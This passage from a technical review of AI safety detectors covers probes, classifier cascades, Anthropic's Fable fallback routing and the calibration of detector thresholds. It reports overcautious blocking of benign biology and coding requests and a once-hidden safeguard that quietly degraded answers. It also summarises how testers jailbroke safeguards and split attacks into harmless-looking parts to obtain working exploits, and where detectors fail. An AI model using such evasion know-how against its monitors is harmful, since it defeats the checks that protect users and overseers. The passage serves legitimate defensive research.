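Across both models, confirmation reduced false positives to 0.0% to 1.1% but caught fewer hazards than the probe alone. Screening sent 90.2% to 93.4% of inputs to the second check but still caught fewer hazards than the better of the two single detectors. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the second check was the better detector, catching 52.9% of hazards on VSCBench and 55.8% on MSSBench, compared with 41.3% and 29.9% for the probe.

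The second check was also slow. On Qwen3-VL, ordinary prefill took 68.0 milliseconds. The probe added about a quarter of a millisecond, while a separate safety pass took 95.8 milliseconds, or 45.3 if it reused stored results from the first pass. Confirmation added an average of 19 to 23 milliseconds per request, and screening added 87 to 90. The confirmation average combines many requests that had almost no delay with some that had the full delay. Processing 32 requests together reduced the time for a pass that reuses stored results to 9.9 milliseconds per request, so the second check might slow a busy service less than these figures suggest.

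### Why the cascades gave different results

Two detectors can catch fewer hazards together than one would alone under the same limit on false positives, even though a flag from either is enough. If each detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless inputs and their errors are independent, together they flag 9.75%. To bring the total down to 5%, each can wrongly flag only about 2.5%, which requires stricter thresholds and lowers the recall of both. Adding the second detector helps only if the extra hazards it catches outnumber those the first one misses because of its stricter threshold.

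Confirmation has the opposite problem, because it can only catch what the first stage passes on, and in the image test the first stage missed most hazards. Anthropic set the first threshold of its earlier two-stage system low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and relied on the second stage to remove the false alarms. The confirmation cascades in the image test flagged far fewer harmless inputs than the 5% they were allowed, so looser thresholds could probably have caught more hazards. Their low false-alarm rate also makes the comparison with the probe somewhat unfair, because the probe would catch fewer hazards too if it had to avoid almost every false alarm. The thresholds depend on only 264 to 343 harmless examples, so the 5% limit allows only about 13 to 17 false alarms.

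The quality of the second check also matters. Anthropic fine-tuned a separate model for it, whereas Zhang, Qiu and colleagues used the same model with different instructions and did not test any purpose-built safety model. On SmolVLM2, the second check was much weaker than the probe, so keeping only the flags raised by both discarded many correct ones. But a weak second check cannot fully explain the cascades' results, because on Qwen3-VL the second check was stronger than the probe and neither cascade did as well as the second check alone.

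The image test therefore shows only that two rules failed with these detectors and thresholds. It did not include deferral or a weighted combination of scores, the two methods that worked on text. A useful next experiment would keep the image probe, lower its threshold until it catches most hazards, and use a purpose-built multimodal classifier as the second stage. But the image probe may be too inaccurate for this. If it has to flag half of all harmless inputs to catch most hazards, the cascade will save little computation.

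A strong probe may not need a second check. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, November 2026) compares a probe from the company Reflection AI with a text monitor based on the language model Kimi K3. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and carries a memory from token to token. The researchers trained it on more than a million labelled passages, mostly from AI agents working on computer security tasks. With both detectors calibrated to flag at most 5% of harmless validation records, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and the text monitor caught 72.7%.

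If a system required both checks to flag a passage at those thresholds, it would catch at most 72.7%. The probe probably had an advantage, because its training labels came from the same procedure as the test labels. The 5% limit is also far looser than Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05%, although Alfano and colleagues chose difficult harmless examples, and ordinary traffic would cause fewer false alarms. At a much stricter limit, the second check might still be worth running.

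## How has risk-based routing worked in deployed products?

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, is probably the best-documented product that routes risky requests to a weaker model. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable is for general use and has extra detectors. When one of them flags a request, a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) usually answers instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

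### How the cyber safeguard works

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes a cascade for cybersecurity requests, modelled on the company's earlier Constitutional Classifiers. A probe on hidden states screens all traffic, and a separate classifier checks what the probe flags. The training data consisted of harmful cyber exchanges, variants that imitate jailbreaks, and attacks from automated red-teaming systems. Anthropic gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model uses software tools over many steps, because these tasks make large-scale abuse possible.

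The cascade almost always caught undisguised attacks. On ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model tries to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working exploits, the cascade flagged 407 of 410 attempts (99.3% recall), after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic does not report how much of each exploit the model had completed by then. A detector that read only the opening prompt might have caught fewer attempts.

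A fallback withholds the capabilities that only the stronger model has. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. But an attacker rerouted to Opus 4.8 may still succeed at many simpler tasks. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 57% of a set of short cyber tasks against Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards, compared with 5% against Fable 5. In the earlier formula for attack success, *a*(flagged) is well above zero for simple attacks, and Anthropic accepts this because weaker models can already help with them.

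Skilled testers made some progress against the detectors. The UK government's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a complete one. A public bounty programme received about 100,000 attempts, which produced two jailbreaks, each for one fairly simple task. However, the programme targeted Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, and participants could not rewind a conversation after a block.

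Attackers can also get past the detectors by dividing an attack into harmless-looking parts. This resembles joint risk, except that the harmless pieces are separate requests instead of an image and a question. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September update, describes ten sessions in which the testing company Trajectory Labs divided attacks this way without showing the model the target or the overall goal. Four sessions ended in a working exploit, with a weaker model supplying the decisive steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced similar results without Fable.

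### Which detectors read hidden states

Only the cyber safeguard's published description mentions hidden states. The table lists what Anthropic has disclosed about each detector, along with its current routing destination. The destinations come from Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which covers Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2.

| Type of request | Disclosed detector | What happens to a flagged request |
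|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Probe on hidden states, then a language-model classifier | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology and chemistry | Classifier trained from written rules; inputs not described | Opus 5 answers |
| Building frontier language models | Classifier; inputs not described | Opus 5 answers |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Classifier; inputs not described | Refusal without fallback |

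Cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8, even though Opus 5 is newer. This may be because Opus 5 wrote a working exploit in 52.4% of attempts in the Firefox test, so sending it flagged requests would provide much of the capability that the fallback is meant to withhold. The right destination for a flagged request may therefore depend on the kind of risk.

Fable accepts images, and its checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results. However, Anthropic's description of the cyber safeguard does not mention images. If Fable processes images as the open models do, the probe could detect their effect on the hidden states, but it might not have learned to recognise harm that comes from an image. The deployment is good evidence that a hidden-state probe can screen all the traffic of a large commercial product, but it provides no evidence about harmful text in images,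 altered pixels or joint risk. The ExploitBench results also do not separate the probe's contribution from the second classifier's.

### How wide to make the safety margin

*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, reports that Fable's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, gives a figure of about 5% of queries. The rate per session can be much higher than the rate per query. For example, if each session has 20 queries and each query has the same independent chance of being flagged, flags in 5% of sessions correspond to flags on 0.26% of queries.

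Flags also cluster by subject, so the average is a poor guide to any one user's experience. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology queries blocked, so a biologist would have seen a fallback for almost every professional question, while someone planning a holiday might never have seen one.

Many of these false alarms were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless, and that this "safety margin" was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A larger margin catches more harmful requests near the boundary. It also helps protect against jailbreaks, since a trick that gets slightly past the classifier may only unlock something harmless.

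In a later post, Anthropic divides cyber requests into four categories. The classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits for a security test. They allow many low-risk dual uses, such as scanning public systems, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin. They are meant to allow benign work, such as debugging, but sometimes block it.

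Anthropic soon widened the margin. Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. On June 12 the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable and Mythos for everyone. When Anthropic investigated, every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic considered this routine defensive work, but still trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Fable returned on July 1 with the new classifier, which also flagged ordinary coding and debugging more often.

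Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic rewrote the rules that define which content to block, adding detailed exceptions for benign uses. It got comments from internal and external experts, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms or lab results now trigger far fewer fallbacks, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

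If the update let no additional harmful requests through, at least 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks in those tests were for requests that Anthropic now considers acceptable. But raising the classifier's threshold would also reduce fallbacks, and it would lower recall. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use content, but doesn't report recall before and after the update. The 85% figure is therefore a much better measure of the benefit to users than of the detector's accuracy.

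Anthropic relaxed the cyber safeguards in Fable 5.1, released on September 1. The model may now search source code for vulnerabilities, but the safeguards still block searches of compiled programs, because attackers are more likely to lack the source code. Fable 5.1 raises fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, though its safeguards still trigger more readily than those of Opus 5. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's November 9 announcement of the latest release, says Fable keeps strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology.

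Mowshowitz defends the wide margin at launch by arguing that the practical alternative was to use Opus all the time. Anthropic makes a similar argument for biology, saying that perfecting the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The argument is persuasive when a wrongly flagged user gets the answer Opus would have given anyway. It is weaker for users whose requests the system blocks without a fallback, and it doesn't justify keeping a wide margin once a more precise detector is available.

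### Telling the user about the change

One of Fable 5's original safeguards made answers worse without notice to the user. It applied to requests about building frontier language models, such as designing the systems used to train them. Anthropic was concerned that Fable could help other developers build dangerous models without adequate protections. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *System Card* quoted the original wording, under which the safeguard would limit Claude's effectiveness and "not be visible to the user". The cyber and biology safeguards were visible from the start.

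Hiding such a safeguard may make it harder to evade. A competitor who sees a block can rephrase the request until it goes through, but may not notice a deliberately weakened answer. But an honest user who triggers the safeguard by mistake can't tell that the answer was weakened. They may rely on bad advice, and they have no reason to report an error or ask another model. These false positives would then be missing from user feedback, which makes the detector harder to improve.

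On June 11, two days after launch, Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback to Opus. The Claude apps now show a notice when the model has changed and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Developers who connect Fable to their own software through the API get a refusal with a reason unless they have set up a fallback.

To discourage repeated probing and disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic now charges for some requests that its safeguards block before the model has written anything. The charge applies to biology, language-model development and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs), which had the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. Anthropic doesn't charge for cyber requests blocked at that stage. A wrongly flagged user in the charged categories can therefore lose money as well as the better answer.

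Visible fallback also makes the product easier to evaluate. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5 first on its Intelligence Index, four points ahead of Opus 4.8, with fallback to Opus 4.8 switched on. That score measures the two models and the routing system together. Because the fallback is visible, an evaluator can count how many answers came from each model. If the safeguard changed answers invisibly, an evaluator couldn't tell whether a low score was due to the model's ability or the safeguard.

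Routing also makes refusal rates harder to interpret. In tests of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of them through the API without a system prompt. Anthropic defined a refusal as declining to engage, so an answer from the fallback model would presumably not count. A product can therefore have a very low refusal rate and still often give users answers from a weaker model than the one they chose.

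### What a wrongly flagged user can do

After a fallback, Opus answers the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. The original request stays in the conversation and can trigger the same safeguard again, so Anthropic suggests editing it before switching back. Users can also turn off automatic switching. The conversation then pauses when the detector flags a message, and they decide whether to rephrase it or send it to another model. Users can report a mistake to help improve the detector, but the report doesn't reverse the decision.

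The main remedy for professionals is to prove who they are. Security specialists and life scientists can apply to verification programmes that relax some of the safeguards. A better probe could not replace verification, because a penetration tester with permission to break into a network and a criminal without it may type exactly the same request, which produces the same hidden states. The system needs information from outside the input to tell them apart.

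### OpenAI's route to a more careful model

In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would switch to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking when it detected signs of acute distress, whichever model the user had selected. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering, and OpenAI expected them to handle these conversations better. Unlike Fable's fallback, which withholds a dangerous capability, this routing is meant to give vulnerable users better answers.

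A programmer whom Fable wrongly flags gets a less capable model, whereas a ChatGPT user who is only joking about a bad day gets one that OpenAI considers at least as good for the purpose, though the reply may be slower and differ in tone. OpenAI can therefore flag more conversations with less harm from false alarms, if it is right about the model it sends them to. It has not published which signals its detector uses, so the router is not evidence for or against using hidden states, with or without images.

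Some users still objected, particularly those who had chosen the older GPT-4o but got answers from a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that month that the router chose a model for each message and that each switch was temporary. Users could find out which model was active by asking ChatGPT, whereas Fable labels rerouted answers automatically.

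## How should a detector's accuracy be measured?

A service that routes live traffic runs its detector at one threshold, so its users experience only the errors made at that threshold. Research papers more often report accuracy, F1 or AUROC, all of which can be high for a detector that would be useless in practice. Most of the evidence for this comes from text-only models, but the same statistics apply to images.

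### How a high score can hide a useless detector

Accuracy is the share of inputs that a detector classifies correctly. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a detector that never flags anything has an accuracy of 99.9%.

F1 depends on the ratio of harmful to harmless inputs in the test. For the MML attack on LLaVA, Liang and colleagues report an F1 of 0.955, with the threshold set at the 90th percentile of about 100 harmless scores. The test had 400 attacks and 400 harmless inputs, so this F1 corresponds to about 38 errors. Essentially all were false alarms, because the MML attacks scored well above the threshold. If the same 400 attacks arrived among 400,000 harmless inputs, the detector would still catch them, but it would also raise about 38,000 false alarms, and F1 would fall to 0.02.

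AUROC does not depend on the mix of risky and safe inputs, but it averages recall over every false positive rate from 0% to 100%, and a service can use only the lowest part of that range. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors for four text models against 12 families of jailbreak. The table shows one of these detectors, a linear probe on Llama-2 with an average AUROC of 0.950. Dolly is a collection of written instructions, and ToxicChat contains prompts from real users.

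| Harmless prompts that set the threshold | Intended false positive rate | Actual rate on ToxicChat | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 5% | 19.8% | 95.4% |
| ToxicChat | 5% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| ToxicChat | 1% | 1.2% | 36.3% |

Every row uses the same probe. At a false positive rate of about 1%, none of the study's detectors that read a model's internal values caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average.

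An average over attacks can hide a near-total failure on one of them. MTK, another detector in the study, had an AUROC of 0.918 on Llama-3 for an attack that adds an optimised suffix to a harmful request, but caught only 0.2% of these attacks at the 5% setting. On Llama-2, it caught 11.4% of them at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. The attacks' scores were so close together that a small change in the threshold changed the result for most of them.

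### Setting a threshold from harmless inputs

To aim for a false positive rate of 5%, a developer scores a set of harmless calibration inputs and puts the threshold at the 95th percentile. With 300 inputs, 15 score above it. Suppose the developer then tests the detector on 300 new harmless inputs of the same kind, and it flags 15 of those too. The observed rate *p* is 5%, but the true rate could be higher or lower. A 95% Wilson interval gives the plausible range:

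(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *n* = 300 and *z* = 1.96, the interval is (0.0564 ± 0.0255)/1.0128, or 3.1% to 8.1%. For a service with a million harmless requests a day, that means 31,000 to 81,000 false alarms. The relative uncertainty is larger at stricter settings. If the detector flags 3 of the 300, the interval is 0.3% to 2.9%.

A developer who must keep the false positive rate below a limit needs a stricter threshold than the percentile gives. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) sets the threshold using the ranks of the calibration scores. If the threshold is the highest of *m* harmless scores, the chance that the true false positive rate exceeds a limit α is at most (1 − α)^*m*. Keeping this chance below 5% takes at least 59 harmless inputs for a limit of 5%, 299 for a limit of 1%, and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. In one of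 Gao's tests, with 372 calibration requests, at most 11 (3.0%) could score above the threshold for the 5% limit to hold with 95% confidence.

These calculations assume that future inputs resemble the calibration inputs. Gao also tested probes on an AI agent that reads tool results containing planted instructions. A threshold set on 100 calibration cases to limit false alarms to 10% gave false alarms in 14 of 75 test cases, or 18.7%. If both sets had come from the same distribution, the chance of so many false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The Dolly threshold in the table above had the same problem. For MTK, thresholds set on Dolly to flag 5% of harmless prompts instead flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of the harmless prompts in ToxicChat, depending on the model. Calibrating on an equally small number of ToxicChat prompts gave fewer false alarms, so the kind of prompt mattered, not just the sample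 size.

Choosing the threshold on the same harmless inputs used to measure accuracy can hide this problem. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) chooses its 1% threshold this way and acknowledges that doing so favours the detectors.

A false positive rate also needs a unit, such as the session or the query in Fable's rates. If a detector runs ten independent checks on each harmless task, and each check has a 5% false positive rate, it will raise at least one false alarm on about 40% of those tasks. Gao's agent tests grouped ten attempts at the same task into one case. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 over single attempts, but with its threshold set to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the planted instructions.

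### When moving the threshold helps

A detector that makes errors on new inputs may only need a different threshold, or it may be ranking the inputs wrongly. The two invented examples below each have three risky and three harmless inputs, and the threshold starts at 0.50.

| Risky inputs | Harmless inputs | Errors at 0.50 | Fewest errors at any threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 | 3 | 0, at a threshold of 0.30 |
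| 0.80, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.70, 0.60, 0.10 | 4 | 2 |

In the first example, every risky input scores above every harmless one (AUROC 1.0), so lowering the threshold removes all the errors. In the second, two harmless inputs outscore two risky ones (AUROC 0.56). A threshold that catches all the risky inputs also flags the two harmless ones, and raising it enough to avoid false alarms misses the two risky ones. Zhang and colleagues call the first problem threshold shift and the second ranking collapse, and found both when they moved probes from one multimodal benchmark to another.

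*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds a third property, calibration. If a detector is well calibrated, about 80% of the inputs it scores at 0.8 are risky. The first example has a perfect ranking but poor calibration, because all the inputs with scores around 0.4 are risky. A developer can correct this by converting the scores to new probabilities, but a conversion that preserves their order can't fix the second example.

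When a detector is applied to a new domain, its ranking of inputs can remain more reliable than its calibration or threshold. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) moved a detector for text models between 20 domains. AUROC, which measures ranking, was at least 0.79 for every pair of domains. The average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies was 2.3 percentage points within a domain and 15.6 across domains. A threshold set for 5% false positives in one domain typically gave about 7% in another, but more than 26% in the worst cases.

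### Leaving out a whole dataset

Ranking can fail too, and the usual test, cross-validation, tends to miss it. The developer trains on part of every dataset and tests on the rest, so the test inputs resemble the training inputs in format and style as well as in content. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) instead trained a probe on all but one of 18 datasets, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The datasets contained about 105,000 text prompts, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and harmless questions.

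| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, leaving out a dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The drop for Llama means that the share of risky–harmless pairs ranked in the wrong order rose about 22-fold, from 0.4% to 8.8%. Results on individual datasets were hard to predict. The probe on Llama caught 98.9% of one set of injections hidden in tool results without having trained on that set, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of them.

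One possible cause of the drop is that the probe relied on recognising the dataset. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a probe could predict their labels this way. A separate classifier on Llama's hidden states identified the right dataset 89.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. But this does not prove that such shortcuts caused the drop. When Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, AUROC changed by only 0.1 points. Seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, changed average accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

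Part of the drop may also come from differences in scale, because the overall AUROC combines scores from probes trained on different data. Ranking was sometimes poor even within a single dataset, with an AUROC as low as 0.655. The threshold with the best F1 also varied widely between datasets, from 0.01 to 0.73.

Fomin also compared raw hidden states with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, each intended to represent a recognisable concept. For Llama, 4,096 numbers became 131,072, of which about 47 were nonzero per token. On datasets left out of training, a probe on these features had an AUROC of only 0.838, compared with 0.912 for a probe on raw hidden states, although the sparse features might be expected to make a probe less dependent on the quirks of a dataset. The two probes used different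 layers, but this is unlikely to explain the gap, because the raw probe was about equally accurate at either layer. On Gemma, the sparse features did better, with an accuracy of 76.2% compared with 68.3% for raw states, so the choice has to be tested for each model.

### Asking the model to classify the input

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) propose a partial remedy. The system adds a 29-token suffix after the user's message, telling the model to begin its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe reads the hidden state at the end of the suffix. The system then discards the suffix and what the model computed for it, so the answer the user receives doesn't change.

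David and Fomin also tried a version of the suffix with the meaningless labels "A" and "B" to find out which part of it matters. The table gives AUROC and then recall at a 1% false positive rate, averaged over nine datasets, each left out of training in turn.

| Model | No suffix | "A" or "B" | "Malicious" or "benign" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.897 / 30.9% | 0.934 / 22.5% | 0.936 / 50.5% |
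| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.942 / 30.2% | 0.953 / 34.4% | 0.947 / 34.7% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.917 / 17.8% | 0.944 / 35.3% | 0.949 / 42.0% |

The Llama row also shows how AUROC can mislead. The meaningless labels raised AUROC by almost four points, nearly as much as the real ones, but lowered recall at the strict threshold by more than eight points. On Llama, an instruction merely to read the message carefully did not improve the average AUROC. Asking for a classification seems to improve the overall ranking, while naming the real classes helps at the threshold a service would use.

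Even with the best suffix, the probes missed roughly half or more of the attacks at a 1% false positive rate. On a dataset of password-extraction attempts, recall was 3.8% on Gemma and 0.5% on Qwen. Developers using the suffix still have to calibrate a threshold on realistic traffic. All the inputs were chat text, so it is unknown whether the suffix would help with images, long conversations or tool results.

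### Which harmless inputs a test needs

Testing a detector on ordinary traffic shows how many false alarms most users will see. Kramár and colleagues used real traffic with personal information removed, along with prompts written for unrelated purposes. They separately tested harmless security questions, multi-turn conversations and very long prompts. They drew the test and validation inputs from different sources so that the threshold could not be fitted to the test.

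Near-miss requests resemble dangerous ones but are harmless. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts flagged 27% of the near-miss prompts in XSTest. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) paired each of 70 harmful requests with a closely matched harmless one. Five probes with an AUROC of at least 0.996 on a broader test scored only 0.701 to 0.860 on these pairs. At their original thresholds, they flagged between 48 and 69 of the 70 harmless requests.

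The probes still scored a harmful request higher than its harmless counterpart in 83% to 93% of pairs. The scores probably depend on the subject of a request as well as its harmfulness, so a harmless request about explosives may score higher than a harmful one about fraud, in which case no single threshold would classify both correctly.

For a vision-language model, near misses should include harmless image-request pairs in which the image or the request looks dangerous by itself. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) tested six safety classifiers on 428 such pairs, and even the best one wrongly flagged 42.5% of them.

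Unusual images, such as medical scans, blurred photographs and charts, need their own test. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) points out that MOSSBench, an earlier benchmark of harmless image requests that look alarming, has only 300 examples, and that a test should also check whether decisions stay the same when an image changes in realistic ways. A developer could compress, crop or resize each harmless picture and count how many cross the detector's threshold.

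Long inputs also need a separate test, especially if the detector uses the highest score of any token. For a vision-language model, this test should include large images and inputs with several images. No image should appear in both the training and the test data.

### Testing against people who adapt

All the tests above use a fixed set of attacks, but a real attacker can see that a request failed, change it and try again. Neither Fomin nor Tehabsim and colleagues test this, and Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. A detector that does well on held-out datasets may therefore still fail against an attacker who keeps adapting.

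Skilled people should test the detector by attacking the complete system, including the route that flagged inputs take. The results are meaningful only if the developer reports what the testers knew about the detector, whether they could see its scores, and how much time and how many attempts they had. The share of testers who eventually succeed matters more than the share of attempts that succeed, because an attacker needs only one success.

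### What a full report should contain

- **The decision.** The report should state what the detector is meant to predict, when it reads the hidden states, and whether an alarm applies to a message, a conversation or a whole task.
- **The threshold.** This includes its value, the rule that set it, and the number and source of the harmless calibration inputs.
- **False positive rates.** The report should give a separate rate, with an interval, for ordinary traffic, near misses, unusual images and long inputs, all at the same threshold.
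- **Recall for each type of attack.** The false positive rate should be one the service can bear, such as 1% or 0.1%, and the report should state the number of examples.
- **Results on left-out datasets.** AUROC is useful here for telling a bad ranking from a bad threshold. If the service uses scores as probabilities, the report should include their calibration error too.
- **Variation between training runs.** Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with examples resembling the suffix attack. On Llama-3, recall for that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average recall for the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%.
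- **A comparison at equal false positive rates.** With both at 3.0%, Fomin found that the safety model Llama Guard caught 97.4% of direct harmful requests and the probe caught 63.9%. For instructions hidden in outside content, Llama Guard caught 27.4% and the probe 60.4%.
- **Adaptive testing and cost.** The report should give the results of attacks by people who adapt, along with the delay and computation that the detector and its route add to flagged and unflagged inputs.

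## Does the detector combine the image with the request?

A detector of joint risk, as in the spoiled-food example, should need both the image and the request. But if either one alone predicts a benchmark's labels, the detector can score well without using both. This is called a modality shortcut. In November 2026, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in public benchmarks and in linear probes on Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B.

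### When the image predicts the label

Conditional entropy measures how uncertain the label still is for someone who knows the image. Suppose image *i* appears in *n*ᵢ of a benchmark's *N* records, and a share *p*ᵢ of those records is risky. Then

*H*(label | image) = Σ (*n*ᵢ/*N*) × *h*(*p*ᵢ), with *h*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The function *h* is 0 if all of an image's records have the same label and 1 bit if they split evenly. The two invented datasets below each have four records.

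| Photograph | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh food | "How should I serve this?" (harmless) | "How should I serve this?" (harmless) |
| Fresh food | "What goes well with this?" (harmless) | "Describe this dish." (harmless) |
| Spoiled food | "How should I serve this?" (risky) | "How should I serve this?" (risky) |
| Spoiled food | "What goes well with this?" (risky) | "Describe this dish." (harmless) |

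In dataset A, each photograph has only one label, so the entropy is 0. A detector that only recognises spoiled food gets every record right. In dataset B, the photograph of spoiled food appears with both labels, so the entropy is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 bits. The detector also needs the request to get every record right.

Zhang and colleagues calculated this entropy for five public benchmarks. They also trained a simple classifier on coarse colour statistics, without any vision-language model, to see whether it could predict the labels.

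| Benchmark | Images with several requests | Entropy given the image | AUROC from colour statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSSBench | 578 of 578 | 0.00 bits | 0.586 |
| VSCBench | 29 of 1,751 | 0.00 bits | 0.593 |
| MOSSBench (one part) | 0 of 76 | 0.00 bits | 0.895 |
| VLGuard | 557 of 999 | 0.716 bits | 0.989 |
| MMSafeAware | 236 of 445 | 0.045 bits | 1.000 |

MSSBench has the same structure as dataset A. The audit covers its 1,200 chat inputs, which *Multimodal Situational Safety* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, labels half safe and half unsafe. Every photograph appears with several requests but always has the same label. VSCBench also has no images with both labels, but this is much less informative because nearly all of its images appear only once and so can have only one label. VLGuard and MMSafeAware include images with both labels, but colour statistics predict most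 or all of their labels.

Zhang and colleagues trained probes on the average hidden state of the image tokens, which cannot depend on a request that comes later. On MSSBench and VSCBench images absent from training, which provide the stronger evidence, these probes had an AUROC of 0.876 to 0.899. A high score on these benchmarks is therefore not evidence that a detector uses the request. The probes may well have detected real hazards, since both benchmarks use the same request for a safe and an unsafe image.

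Adding the request barely improved detection. The researchers trained probes at the final prompt token, once with the real request and once with a neutral placeholder. In 12 of 16 comparisons on new images, the real request did not improve AUROC, and in the other four the gain was below 0.02. Yet changing the request given to an already trained probe changed up to a third of its decisions. A detector's decisions can therefore depend on the request even when the request adds no useful information.

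### A shortcut in the image files

*What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026), an independent audit from the same month, found a much cruder cue in MSSBench: image size. Labeling an input unsafe whenever the image's longest side is over 640 pixels gives the correct label for 82.3% of the chat inputs. This rule works because the benchmark's safe images came from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, while its unsafe ones came from the web. Of seven commercial models that classified the same inputs, only Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the rule, at 88.4%. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 74.2%.

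The models do not seem to rely on image size. Padding every image to the same square dimensions lowered the AUROC of the two best open models by at most 0.013. Image size is a greater concern for a trained probe, because training favours any feature that predicts the labels.

Barrios and Barrios released a corrected set of 88 pairs in which the safe and unsafe images are similar in size. The size rule drops to 50% on this set, while Claude Opus 5.5 scores 92.0%. The correction removes the main cue to an image's source, but others may remain. A classifier that uses only file properties such as dimensions and compression still has an AUROC of 0.60, and the two sources may also differ in photographic style.

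### When the request predicts the label

Zhang and colleagues removed the image shortcut by using 198 photographs from MOSSBench, each paired with one harmless and one harmful request. Because every photograph has both labels, a detector that uses only the image can do no better than chance. Probes at the final prompt token, where they had access to both the image and the request, reached an AUROC of 0.939 on Qwen3-VL and 0.907 on SmolVLM2.

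The researchers then replaced every photograph with a plain grey canvas of the same size and trained new probes. These did slightly better, with AUROCs of 0.9645 and 0.936, so the photographs had added nothing. Sentence structure and other differences in wording were enough to separate the two kinds of request, even without alarming vocabulary. On the 133 pairs that contained none of 80 hazard-related terms, the grey-canvas probes still scored 0.976 and 0.973.

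*VLSBench* (2024) had already described a related problem it called visual leakage, in which the request reveals the danger in the image. To avoid this, it paired harmless text with both safe and unsafe images.

Barrios and Barrios found a strong text shortcut in HoliSafe too. They compared inputs that are safe in every respect with inputs whose image and request are unsafe only together. Molmo2-O-7B told the two apart with an AUROC of 0.914 without the image and 0.874 with it. Seven of the 14 open models they tested did better without the image. The router-logit probe from Yang and colleagues did very well on HoliSafe's jointly unsafe inputs, but part of its success may come from the wording of the requests. Training the same probe on the requests alone would show how much.

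In another part of MSSBench, which shows simulated household scenes, most models did well only when the request was worded differently in the safe and unsafe cases. On 150 pairs with identical requests, all 14 models had an AUROC between 0.465 and 0.598, close to chance. A probe on the hidden states of Qwen3.5-2B reached 66.0% on these pairs, so the hidden states held only a little more usable information than the model's answers.

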